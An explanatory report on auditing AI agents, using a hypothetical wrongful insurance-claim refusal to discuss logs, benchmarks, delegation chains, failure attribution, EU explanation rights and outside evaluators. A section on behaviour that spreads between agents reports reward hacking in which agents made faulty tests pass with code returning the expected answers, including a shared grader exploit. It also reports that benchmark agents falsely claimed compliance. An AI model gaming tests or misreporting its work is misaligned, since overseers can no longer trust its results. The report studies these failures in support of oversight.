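if some f in F is missing from F̂(s) for every s in S, then π(L) = ⊥

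The symbol ⊥ means "undecidable". For the approval rule, F contains the sum, the decision, the time of the letter, the result of the approval step and the time of that result. The insurer's log has the first three.

An auditor can decide the rule only if the relevant entries together contain every field in F, including the approval result. Without that result, the rule would stay undecidable even if the insurer logged every word the model read and every number the vendor returned.

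Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". The proposition is also slightly too strict, because it requires the same fields in every case. A refusal of €900 needs no approval, so the sum alone shows that the agent complied. But under the proposition as written, that refusal would also be undecidable if the log had no approval field. An insurer would do better to work out which fields each kind of case requires.

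The result is useful for designing the log. Before an agent goes live, someone can list the facts needed to check each rule and see whether the log has a field for each one. A missing field is easy to add at that point, but nobody can reliably fill it in afterwards.

To measure how well a log does across a whole set of rules, Nian and colleagues define the share of structural policies that can be decided from it:

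share decidable = (rules with a verdict of "comply" or "violate") / (all rules in the set)

Suppose the insurer had four structural rules for refusals: the agent must retrieve the policy wording first, obtain a fraud score, refuse only above the limit in its settings, and get approval above €1,500. The log shows whether the agent followed each rule except the one on approval, so the share of rules that can be checked from the log is 75%.

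This figure counts proven violations as decided, so it would be 100% even if the log proved that the agent broke all four rules. It also weights the rules equally, so the insurer could raise it to 90% by adding six trivial rules that are easy to check, without learning anything more about the approval. An organisation with no structural rules scores 100% by convention.

### How often agents follow written policies

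With a good enough record, researchers can measure how often agents follow policies. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office work governed by long company handbooks. Its 65 tasks, 13 of them in insurance, are set at ten fictional companies. Each agent gets a folder of files, simulated email and other office software, and a short request, such as to handle the day's unread messages according to the handbook. The handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages, and the agent has to find the relevant rules itself.

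The researchers changed details in the handbook for every task, including who may approve something and above what sum, so a model can't rely on a version it has seen before. Two tasks also include an outdated copy of the handbook. Similarly, an agent at the insurer that remembered the old fraud limit would apply the wrong limit.

Small programs grade the results by inspecting the final state of the files and software. About 28% of the 824 criteria check that the agent did not do something forbidden. In one task, the agent must schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already has 283 events, and it fails unless the calendar ends up with exactly 286.

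Each of thirty model configurations attempted every task four times. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion. The best, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of attempts, and most configurations of leading models passed fewer than 25%.

The best agent may still have followed most of the rules. A task has about 13 criteria on average. If an agent met each one 92.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 13 in only 36% of attempts and miss at most one in about 75%. This fits Panavas and colleagues' finding that allowing one failed criterion roughly doubled the leading models' scores. A single miss may be only a nuisance, such as a wrong subject line, but it could also be a breach, such as a missing approval.

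The ways agents failed are more informative than the totals. Some agents ran a required check and then acted against its result. Others lost details of a rule during a long task, or followed a plausible request from a colleague who had no authority to make it. Some reported that they had complied when they had not.

The tasks contain deliberate traps, and an insurer's daily claims may be more routine. The results are from July 2026, and newer models may do better. But the agents in this test had access to the handbook, and no one can be certain that the travel insurer's agent did.

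An older line of tests uses shorter policies. In τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks require the agent to refuse a request, others to make a correct change, and success depends on the final state of the database and on whether certain statements about the run are true. An agent that cancelled a ticket without checking whether the fare allowed it could therefore pass if the fare happened to allow it.

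Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) argue in *PolicyGuard* that following a policy should include such preliminary checks, along with asking the customer to confirm. They added a second model that reads the same conversation as the agent, compares the planned action with the policy and tells the agent what to correct. They measured the share of airline tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts. This is a demanding measure, because an agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would score only 41%. The second model raised the share by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so these gains amount to six, three and six tasks. The results suggest that a separate check helps, but they don't show precisely how much.

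### When a model interprets the rule

A company can also take the decision about a rule away from the agent. With *policy-as-code*, engineers write a rule in a form that software evaluates before each action. For the approval rule, it might be:

if action = "send refusal" and sum > 1500, then hold for approval

The software then writes each evaluation to a *decision log*, with the rule's version, the facts it used and the result. In the travel case, an entry showing "1840 > 1500, held", followed by a manager's name, answer and time, would answer the approval question. Aegis, the tool-checking program that Nian and colleagues describe, keeps such records and marks each call as allowed, blocked or waiting for a person.

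Many rules are harder to write as a comparison of two numbers. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) therefore combines fixed rules with rules that a language model evaluates. Its example is an agent that writes emails and needs a person's approval "after email is generated". The log shows that a model judged this condition to be met because the activity record contained an entry for a generated email. The example is an illustration, and the framework has not yet been tried in a working business.

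That condition is easy to verify. Suppose instead that the insurer's rule required approval for "large or sensitive refusals", and the log contained the entry "condition not met: routine travel claim". The entry would accurately record the model's conclusion, but it would not show whether €1,840 counts as large, whether the model would reach the same conclusion tomorrow, or whether it reached the conclusion for the stated reason. An auditor who counted such entries as proof of compliance would be assuming that the model had interpreted the rule correctly.

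To test that reading, the insurer would have to keep a record of the rule's wording, which version of the model was used and all the input it received. Experienced staff would then have to judge a sample of the same cases without seeing the model's answers. The insurer could also limit the damage from a misreading by letting the model add an approval step but never waive one that a fixed rule requires.

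Even exact rules can fail when software applies them one action at a time. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that break a policy even though every step passes its check and no component malfunctions. If an agent split the travel claim into two parts of €920 and refused each separately, it would never trigger the approval rule. The decision log would contain two correct entries, and the customer would have lost €1,840 without anyone reviewing the decision. To catch this, the check has to add up all parts of the same claim.

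### What the customer may be told

The insurer holds most of this evidence. What the customer can obtain depends largely on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and on the Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the assessment had been made, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit. What the firm told her evidently did not match the assessment that led to the refusal.

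The Court decided that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so a general description of how a company scores people would not be enough if it did something else in her case. The explanation must also be concise and understandable. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed list of every step would meet that requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

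For the travel claim, such an explanation could read: "We refuse claims with a fraud score above 0.75. Yours was 0.81 because your file included another person's records. With only your own records it would have been 0.62, and we would not have refused." The insurer could write this only after finding the merge. It may not have to mention that the limit was 0.85 a week earlier, because the judgment concerns the procedure applied to this customer, not the procedure's history.

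The insurer or the vendor might object that the limit and the scoring method are trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that objects on that ground must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much of it, if any, the customer may see. The same applies to information about other people. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake.

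The right to an explanation applies to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it matters whether a manager approved the refusal. If nobody did, the customer has a strong case for an explanation. If a manager did, the insurer could argue that a person made the decision and that the right does not apply, but it has no evidence of the approval to support that argument.

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, even when a decision is not fully automated. Under *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*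 (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that such explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so the research programme AlgoSoc considers it relevant only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

Article 86 would fill the gap left by a human approval only if the agent were a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and an agent that handles travel claims probably isn't. Even if a travel policy's medical cover counted as health insurance, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude systems that manage health claims, because checking a claim is different from assessing a risk or setting a price. By contrast, a system that flags possible fraud in applications for public sickness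 benefits is high-risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk, so the refused customer would have more rights if the payment had come from the state.

The timing is uncertain too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable, and Article 86 is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed. But that chapter determines which Annex III systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish final guidelines.

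So if a manager approved the refusal, the customer may have no right to an explanation under either law. They could still ask for a copy of the personal data the insurer holds about them, because that right does not depend on how the insurer made the decision. The copy might reveal the merge, unless a clerk had first removed the other customer's records to protect that person's privacy.

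## Connections between agents and responsibility for the result

To explain the refusal, an investigator has to trace the steps taken by the scoring vendor's agent and the claims agent, and the link between them. A copy of the customer's data would not show what the vendor's agent did with it.

### How agents connect

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common format for an agent's requests to its tools. A claims agent could use it to open a customer's file. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, covers requests between agents. One agent reads another's agent card to see what that agent can do, then sends it a task such as scoring a claim. An agent can also start *sub-agents*, which take on parts of a job and may exist for only a few minutes.

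Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages. If several agents read and write the same notes, code or record of finished work, each works partly from what the others have written.

At the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues supported MCP, but only six, all enterprise platforms, supported A2A. Support for a protocol doesn't mean customers use it, but an insurer was evidently more likely to find a standard way to connect its agent to a database than to another company's agent.

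Neither A2A nor MCP does much to establish who is at the other end of a connection. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, points out that the identities on A2A agent cards are self-declared. Prakash also cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, which found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. According to Prakash, MCP added optional support in 2026 for OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one service act for a user at another, so a higher proportion of servers may now check their callers.

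### Who is calling

Many organisations cannot tell their own agents apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If the insurer's claims agent and its marketing agent used the same key, the vendor's log would show that the insurer had asked for a score, but not which agent made the request.

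Websites have a similar problem with agents that visit them. Seven of the thirty products in the index publish stable identifiers, which are a fixed name the agent sends with each request and the network addresses it uses. Six products send names that look like an ordinary Chrome browser's and use home or local addresses, so their visits resemble a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests. Anyone can copy a name, but a website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes.

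A published identifier helps only if the company always uses it. Staufer and colleagues give the example of Perplexity, which publishes names for its web crawlers, but the internet company Cloudflare documented undeclared crawlers that used generic names to get around websites' blocks.

### What a map of connections has to show

Knowing the names of the agents is only a start. A useful map would also show what authority each one had, what passed between them and what got lost on the way. For the travel claim, it would have four main links:

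| Link | Authority | What passed along it | What may be missing from the insurer's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database to claims agent | Permission to read claim files | The merged file | That the file contained two people's records |
| Claims agent to scoring agent | The insurer's agreement with the vendor | A request for a score | Exactly what the vendor's agent received |
| Scoring agent to claims agent | The same agreement | The score of 0.81 | The model version, and any warning about the file |
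| Claims agent to customer | Permission to send refusals, with approval above €1,500 | The refusal | The approval, if there was one |

The warning in the third row is hypothetical, but such warnings are easy to lose. If the vendor's software had detected two dates of birth in the file but returned only a number, the claims agent could not have taken the conflict into account.

Sending a customer number instead of a file carries a different risk, because the two companies may disagree about which records belong to that customer. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that even a single system can consistently break its declared rule for when two records refer to the same thing, although every log entry is correct.

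Most records cover the last link in a chain of agents better than the earlier ones. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's software to fetch sensitive data. The log shows that the second agent made the request, but not that the first agent started the task or that the system chose the software during the run. Their own monitoring program, Aegis, also records which agent carried out an action but not the full chain behind it.

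When several agents contribute to a result, the investigator needs the whole network of exchanges that led to it, which may not form a single chain.

### Passing on authority

An agent that delegates a task to another agent may also pass on its permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the last agent in a chain of delegation can be properly identified and still take an action that has little to do with what the user authorised. For example, an agent that only has to summarise documents should not gain the right to change them just because the agent that called it has that right.

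Signed delegation is meant to prevent this. Each party in the *delegation chain*, the sequence of people, agents and tools through which a task passes, signs a grant of authority to the next. *SentinelAgent* (2026) sets three conditions for a chain:

1. The first grant comes from a person.
2. Whoever receives one grant is the one who makes the next.
3. Each grant after the first contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can replace a link unnoticed.

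Prakash's protocol, the Agent Identity Protocol, also requires that authority never widens along the chain:

scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ scopeᵢ

In other words, everything that one grant permits must already have been permitted by the grant before it.

Suppose a claims manager had signed a grant that let the claims agent read files, request fraud scores and refuse claims of up to €1,500. The claims agent could then have let the scoring agent read this one file for an hour, but could not have let it refuse claims. When the claims agent tried to refuse a claim for €1,840, the software that sends letters would have stopped because the sum was above the grant's limit. A manager would have had to sign a new grant, and that signature would have been the missing record of approval.

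*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how to check such a chain. The software starts with the last grant and works back to the first, checking that each grant has a valid signature, that it gives no more authority than the one before it and that nobody has revoked it. It never relies on an earlier check, since a manager might have revoked a grant in the meantime.

In Prakash's design, the agent that finishes the work can add a final entry with a hash of the result, its cost and whether anyone verified it. The complete chain then shows who authorised the action, which agents it passed through, what limits applied, what the result was and whether anyone independently checked it. The final entry is optional, though, so a valid chain may leave out the result and the check.

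Prakash tested the protocol with 600 attempted attacks of six kinds, and it rejected all of them. In a trial with several agents, it added 2.35 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of the total time, so the delay is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. However, these are the designer's own tests, and they don't show how well the protocol would work between companies with different systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that for a chain between organisations, they also need an arrangement for recognising each other's identities and permissions.

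Sources disagree somewhat about how much existing standards already do. Prakash writes that exchanging one OAuth token for another leaves no record of the original chain. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's token-exchange extension can record the sequence of parties but lacks a way to calculate and enforce narrower authority at each step. An organisation may therefore be able to find out who passed on a task even though nothing stopped them from passing on too much authority.

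Like a signed log, a valid chain of grants would not have revealed the merged file.

### Declared and observed identity

An agent can keep its name and its key while its behaviour changes. Otsuka and colleagues therefore define an agent's identity as a continuing relationship between what someone has declared the agent to be and what others observe it doing. A passport photo can identify a person because faces change slowly, but an agent's instructions can change overnight, many copies of it can run at once, and the same model can respond differently to the same input.

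*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes checking whether an agent's behaviour over a set period is consistent with its registered configuration, and calls a mismatch a "coherence failure". If the insurer had registered its claims agent with a limit of 0.85, a refusal at 0.81 would have been a coherence failure, and could have alerted someone to the changed setting within a week. The check would have found no mismatch if the person who lowered the limit had also updated the registration.

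This works well for a number, but not for a description such as "fair and careful".

### Finding the decisive step

When a system of several agents fails, developers want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. This is called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the first benchmark for it, Who&When, from 184 failures of 127 systems. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success:

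Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

Here τ is the failed run, and τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the benchmark counts only the earliest.

For the travel claim, that rule would probably point to the step where the agent read the file, because that came before the agent applied the limit. But the order of these steps doesn't show which problem mattered more. Both problems also began outside the run and may have arisen without either agent making a mistake. The claims agent read the file it was given and applied the limit in its settings.

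TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a different rule. It attributes a failure to a later step if that step was supposed to catch the error and didn't. If the insurer's approval step was meant to catch wrongful refusals, the blame would move there, so two reasonable benchmarks could give different answers about the same refusal.

Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the decisive error. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Their logs contained only what each agent had produced, not what it had received. Chen and colleagues suspected that this made the task unnecessarily hard, so they collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs, tool calls and descriptions of the system. They then removed parts of the record to see how much worse an AI investigator did:

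| What the investigator could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

The improvement of "up to 76%" in the abstract is relative, because 30 is about 76% more than 17. With the full record, the investigator found the right step in 13 more failures out of every 100, but still got about 70 wrong.

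When the investigator could also rerun the system from a suspected step, its accuracy rose to 33.3%. All these figures come from tests in which it had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, its step accuracy on the full record was 26.1%. This figure may be a better guide to a disputed claim, where nobody yet knows the right decision.

People find this difficult too. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant, agreement between the annotators' first, independent labels was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The annotators settled the uncertain cases by discussion, so some model answers counted as wrong may be ones that a competent person would also have given.

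### What newer models add

In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues returned to Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. They asked whether models fail to find the decisive step or find it but fail to name it. They trained probes to identify that step from the activations of seven small open models.

The probes usually did much better than the models' own answers. On the shorter runs, for example, Qwen 7B identified the right step 14.3% of the time when asked in the best way, while a probe of the same model was right 47.6% of the time. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". That may be too strong, because the probes had been trained on labelled failures and the models had not. A probe could partly have learned what kind of step annotators tend to choose.

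A further experiment by Zheng and colleagues supports the idea. They found parts of each model that tended to focus on the failing step, and used the signal from those parts to adjust the ones that write the answer. This identified the failing step more accurately than every prompting method they tried, for all seven models and on both short and long runs. They used labelled examples to find those parts, but the method needs no labels for a new run.

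Larger models have also improved. When the researchers asked them directly, GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the shorter runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the longer ones. Both did better than any of the probes in the small models. On the longer runs, the large models scored 25% to 39% and the small ones 0% to 11%. Zheng and colleagues say that the large models only "modestly" outperform the small ones on these runs, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of that size, even though the percentages imply a sample of only 28 longer runs.

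An insurer could use such a model to decide where to look first, but it would be unwise to rely on it to assign blame.

### When only the text survives

These methods need a log, but results are often separated from their logs, for example when someone pastes an agent's answer into an email or a ticketing system. Nian and colleagues describe a method for such cases called implicit execution tracing. While each agent writes, software slightly shifts the agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later look for these patterns and estimate which agent wrote which part.

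In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Picking an agent at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods scored well below that, so the measure is probably stricter than simply choosing an agent, but 24.5% accuracy would still be weak evidence that a particular agent was responsible.

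The method recovers the authors and order of the passages in a final text, but not which agent called which. It works only if someone set up the patterns before the agents wrote anything. In the travel case, it might confirm that the claims agent wrote the refusal. It could not trace the score, because "0.81" contains no choice of words that could carry a pattern.

### Behaviour that spreads between agents

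Sometimes the explanation for a result is missing even when every agent's own log is complete. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to get around tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the answer the test expected.

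When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared record. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and showed every agent the previous round's work of six neighbours. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheating agents rose to 30% within a few rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison alone could reflect other differences between parts of a network, but Vaid found the same effect in controlled experiments that changed only what the record contained.

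A full log of one cheating agent would show the neighbour's code and the program the agent wrote after reading it, but not where the neighbour had picked up the idea or how many other agents had done the same. Comparing the programs might not help, because in one experiment every agent that cheated had written original code. Testing the agent alone before deployment would also have given a misleading cheating rate of about 7%. To trace how the cheating spread, an investigator would need to know which shared entries each agent had read, and when.

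The results may not apply to every agent. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites tests by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In the large networks, the cheating stopped when the agents moved to a second problem.

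Something similar happened in a run at Google DeepMind, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). A hundred agents were working on 71 open problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the program that marked their answers. The method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and 27 minutes later the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

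The agents wrote the forbidden code, but whoever designed the automated check also contributed to the result. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent was much less effective once the check had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

### Turning causes into shares of responsibility

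Hu and colleagues propose a formula for dividing responsibility among several parties. A party's share, ρ, depends on its causal contribution, κ (how much less likely the harm would have been without its decisions), and on whether it could have foreseen the harm:

ρ(p, ω) ∝ κ(p, ω, τ) × F(p, ω)

Σ ρ(p, ω) + ρ_inst(ω) = 1

F is 1 if a reasonably informed party in p's role should have anticipated the harm ω, and 0 otherwise, so a firm can't escape responsibility by avoiding information it ought to have had. Any responsibility that the individual parties don't bear goes to ρ_inst, the share borne by institutions that could have prevented or compensated for the harm, for example through standards, monitoring or compensation schemes, but failed to.

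In the travel case, the merge and the lowered limit each have a κ of 1, because undoing either would have prevented the refusal. The scores therefore have to be scaled to add up to one. If both were foreseeable and no share of responsibility remains for institutions, each gets a share of 1/(1 + 1), or one half.

A good argument for an equal split is that the refusal needed both causes. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint result, also gives an equal split. It is calculated by adding the causes in every possible order and crediting whichever one completes the set. Each of the two necessary causes comes last in half the orders, so each gets half the credit.

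But an equal split ignores what kind of acts these were. The merge was a mistake, while lowering the limit was presumably deliberate and exposed every customer to a greater risk of refusal. However, if the insurer had good evidence that 0.75 was the better limit, lowering it was not wrong, and most of the blame should fall on the merge. The formula cannot reflect this, because κ depends only on what would have happened otherwise.

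Because the test of foreseeability is yes-or-no, the shares of responsibility can also change abruptly depending on how the harm is defined. Someone who lowers a fraud limit should expect more honest customers to be refused, but could hardly have known about this particular merge. That person bears half the responsibility if "the harm" means a wrongful refusal in general, but may bear none if it means a refusal caused by another customer's records. A graded measure of foreseeability would avoid such jumps, though someone would still have to choose the grades.

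The shares also depend on how finely an investigator divides the causes. If one employee had proposed the merge and another had confirmed it, and either could have prevented it, there would be three causes with a κ of 1. The share for lowering the limit would then fall from a half to a third, even though that decision was the same.

The missing approval is even harder to score. If nobody reviewed the refusal, the missing approval's κ is the chance that a reviewer would have stopped the refusal. If that chance were 30% (an invented figure), the three scores would be 1, 1 and 0.3, and the shares would be about 43%, 43% and 13%. The scoring vendor's share depends on what one assumes would have replaced its score. Without any score there would have been no refusal, but another vendor's model might have scored the merged file similarly.

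The formula would fail to assign responsibility for some harms. Suppose the file had contained two separate errors, either of which would have pushed the score above the limit. Correcting only one would have made no difference, so each would have a κ of 0 and neither would receive a share. Hu and colleagues would assign the remainder to institutions, which seems wrong if two careless people caused the problem. Their conditions also don't determine how large the remainder should be in ordinary cases. For the travel claim, shares of 50%, 50% and 0% satisfy the formula, and so do 30%, 30% and 40%.

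Hu and colleagues accept that people will disagree about responsibility. They suggest scoring each party separately on dimensions such as law, ethics and professional practice, with weights that each field sets for itself in advance. They think that if the weights are stated openly, people can at least see where they disagree. That is an advantage over an unexplained verdict, but the underlying judgements are still just as open to dispute.

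One of their examples shows how much assigning responsibility still depends on judgement. A monitor flagged warning signs in a web-browsing agent's run, including a badly chosen search and a detour to an outside search engine. The researchers linked the search to the developer of the agent's skill, who had not specified where it should look, and the detour to the platform operator, who had not restricted where the agent could go. Both links are plausible, but the monitor did not establish them, and the example includes no numerical shares of responsibility.

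The formula is therefore more useful for organising an investigation than for settling one. To apply it, the investigator has to list the parties and state what would have happened without each one's decisions and what each should have foreseen. The customer does not need to wait for the exact shares, because the insurer can reverse the refusal once it knows that the correct score was 0.62 and work out afterwards who should bear the cost.

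## What visibility cannot do when agents act on their own

The insurer can still correct the refusal months later by paying the €1,840, though that may be little comfort to a customer who has borrowed money in the meantime. Other actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email that a journalist has since read or deleting a folder that had no backup. Someone who reads the log afterwards can find out why such an act happened and perhaps help prevent another, but is too late to stop the first.

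### Approval before the act

The obvious remedy is to make the agent wait for a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper about large networks of agents, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that a person verify financial transactions and outside communications before they affect the real world. Chan suggests flagging only transactions above a set sum, much like the insurer's rule on refusals above €1,500.

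Approval costs time, and a rough calculation shows when it is worth having:

value of a check = chance the decision is wrong × chance the reviewer notices × harm avoided

Suppose 2% of refusals are wrong and a manager reviewing them would notice 30% of the wrong ones (both figures are invented). Reviewing the refusal of a €1,840 claim is then worth 0.02 × 0.3 × €1,840, or about €11. If the manager's time costs €40 an hour, that covers about 17 minutes of review. For a €100 claim, it covers less than one minute, so it makes sense to review only refusals of claims above a limit such as €1,500.

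The weak point is the assumed 30% chance that a manager notices an error. At an error rate of 2%, a manager sees 49 correct refusals for every wrong one and is unlikely to read the fiftieth as carefully as the first. If routine approval lowers the chance of noticing an error to 5%, the check is worth €1.84, or less than three minutes of the manager's time. A manager who saw only a score of 0.81 and a limit of 0.75 would probably have approved this refusal anyway.

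Delay matters less for a refusal letter than for blocking a stolen card. The insurer could also make more actions reversible so that fewer need approval. For example, it could hold each refusal letter for a day before sending it, and have agents move files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them.

Approving decisions one at a time cannot replace reading the log, because some harms appear only across many decisions. A manager could approve a hundred refusals without noticing that honest people in certain postcodes receive higher scores. But other problems develop too quickly for occasional log reviews to catch in time. In the Google DeepMind run described earlier, cheating spread in under half an hour, so even a daily review would have been too late.

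### More traces than anyone can read

Suppose an organisation's agents complete 1,000 runs of 60 steps each, and a person spends ten seconds reading each step:

1,000 × 60 × 10 seconds = 600,000 seconds ≈ 167 hours

That is more than four working weeks. If the agents did all this in a day, the organisation would need 21 people reading for eight hours a day. Ten seconds is also optimistic, because it is long enough to see that an agent opened a customer's file but not to notice that the file describes two people.

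At the same speed, one person could read a random sample of 50 runs in a little over eight hours. If ten of the 1,000 runs contained a serious error, the sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. If only one did, the chance would be 5%. Random sampling is therefore useful for estimating how often common errors happen, but it is likely to miss a rare one.

The insurer could choose the runs more selectively, for instance by reading every refusal with a score between 0.75 and 0.85. This would have picked out the travel claim, but only if the person choosing the runs knew that the limit had changed. Reading some runs at random is still worthwhile because it can find problems nobody suspects.

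Another option is to have a language model read every run. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it flags 90% of the runs with a serious error and 5% of the others. If ten of 1,000 runs were bad, it would flag nine of them and about 50 good ones. A person could read those 59 runs in about ten hours, instead of spending 167 hours on all 1,000, but would miss one bad run.

The organisation also needs to check the 90% figure. Reading 50 of the unflagged runs would have only about a 5% chance of finding the one the model missed. A better test is to insert runs with known errors and count how many the model catches, though invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Such a test is worthwhile because the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to check agents' reports was much more lenient than a person.

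A short program could find some errors without anyone having to read the files. It could list every refusal above €1,500 that has no approval on record, or every file with two dates of birth, and it would give the same answer each time. The travel claim would have been on the first list, and probably on the second. People and models would still have to read the files to find mistakes that nobody has yet written a rule to catch.

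### What outsiders are allowed to see

The insurer can read its own log, but the refused customer doesn't hold the log and may not be entitled to it. An independent examiner could read it on the customer's behalf and publish a conclusion. In late 2026, AI companies began to try something similar for the safety of their models, though not for individual decisions.

They did so under pressure. Reports of agents acting outside their instructions had been appearing every week or two since late August, according to Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because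 some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see that information instead, and share evidence and conclusions with the public.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

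METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It shows how much redaction can matter, although its redaction terms were broader and let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

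METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have read it differently, but outsiders cannot check and must rely on METR's competence and independence instead of the evidence. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

OpenAI's arrangements give outsiders less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms for six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.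 The three arrangements compare like this:

| | METR at Anthropic, October terms | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | Models, training records and monitoring information, within an agreed scope |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
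| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it considers redactions justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions | The conditions and limitations of its work |

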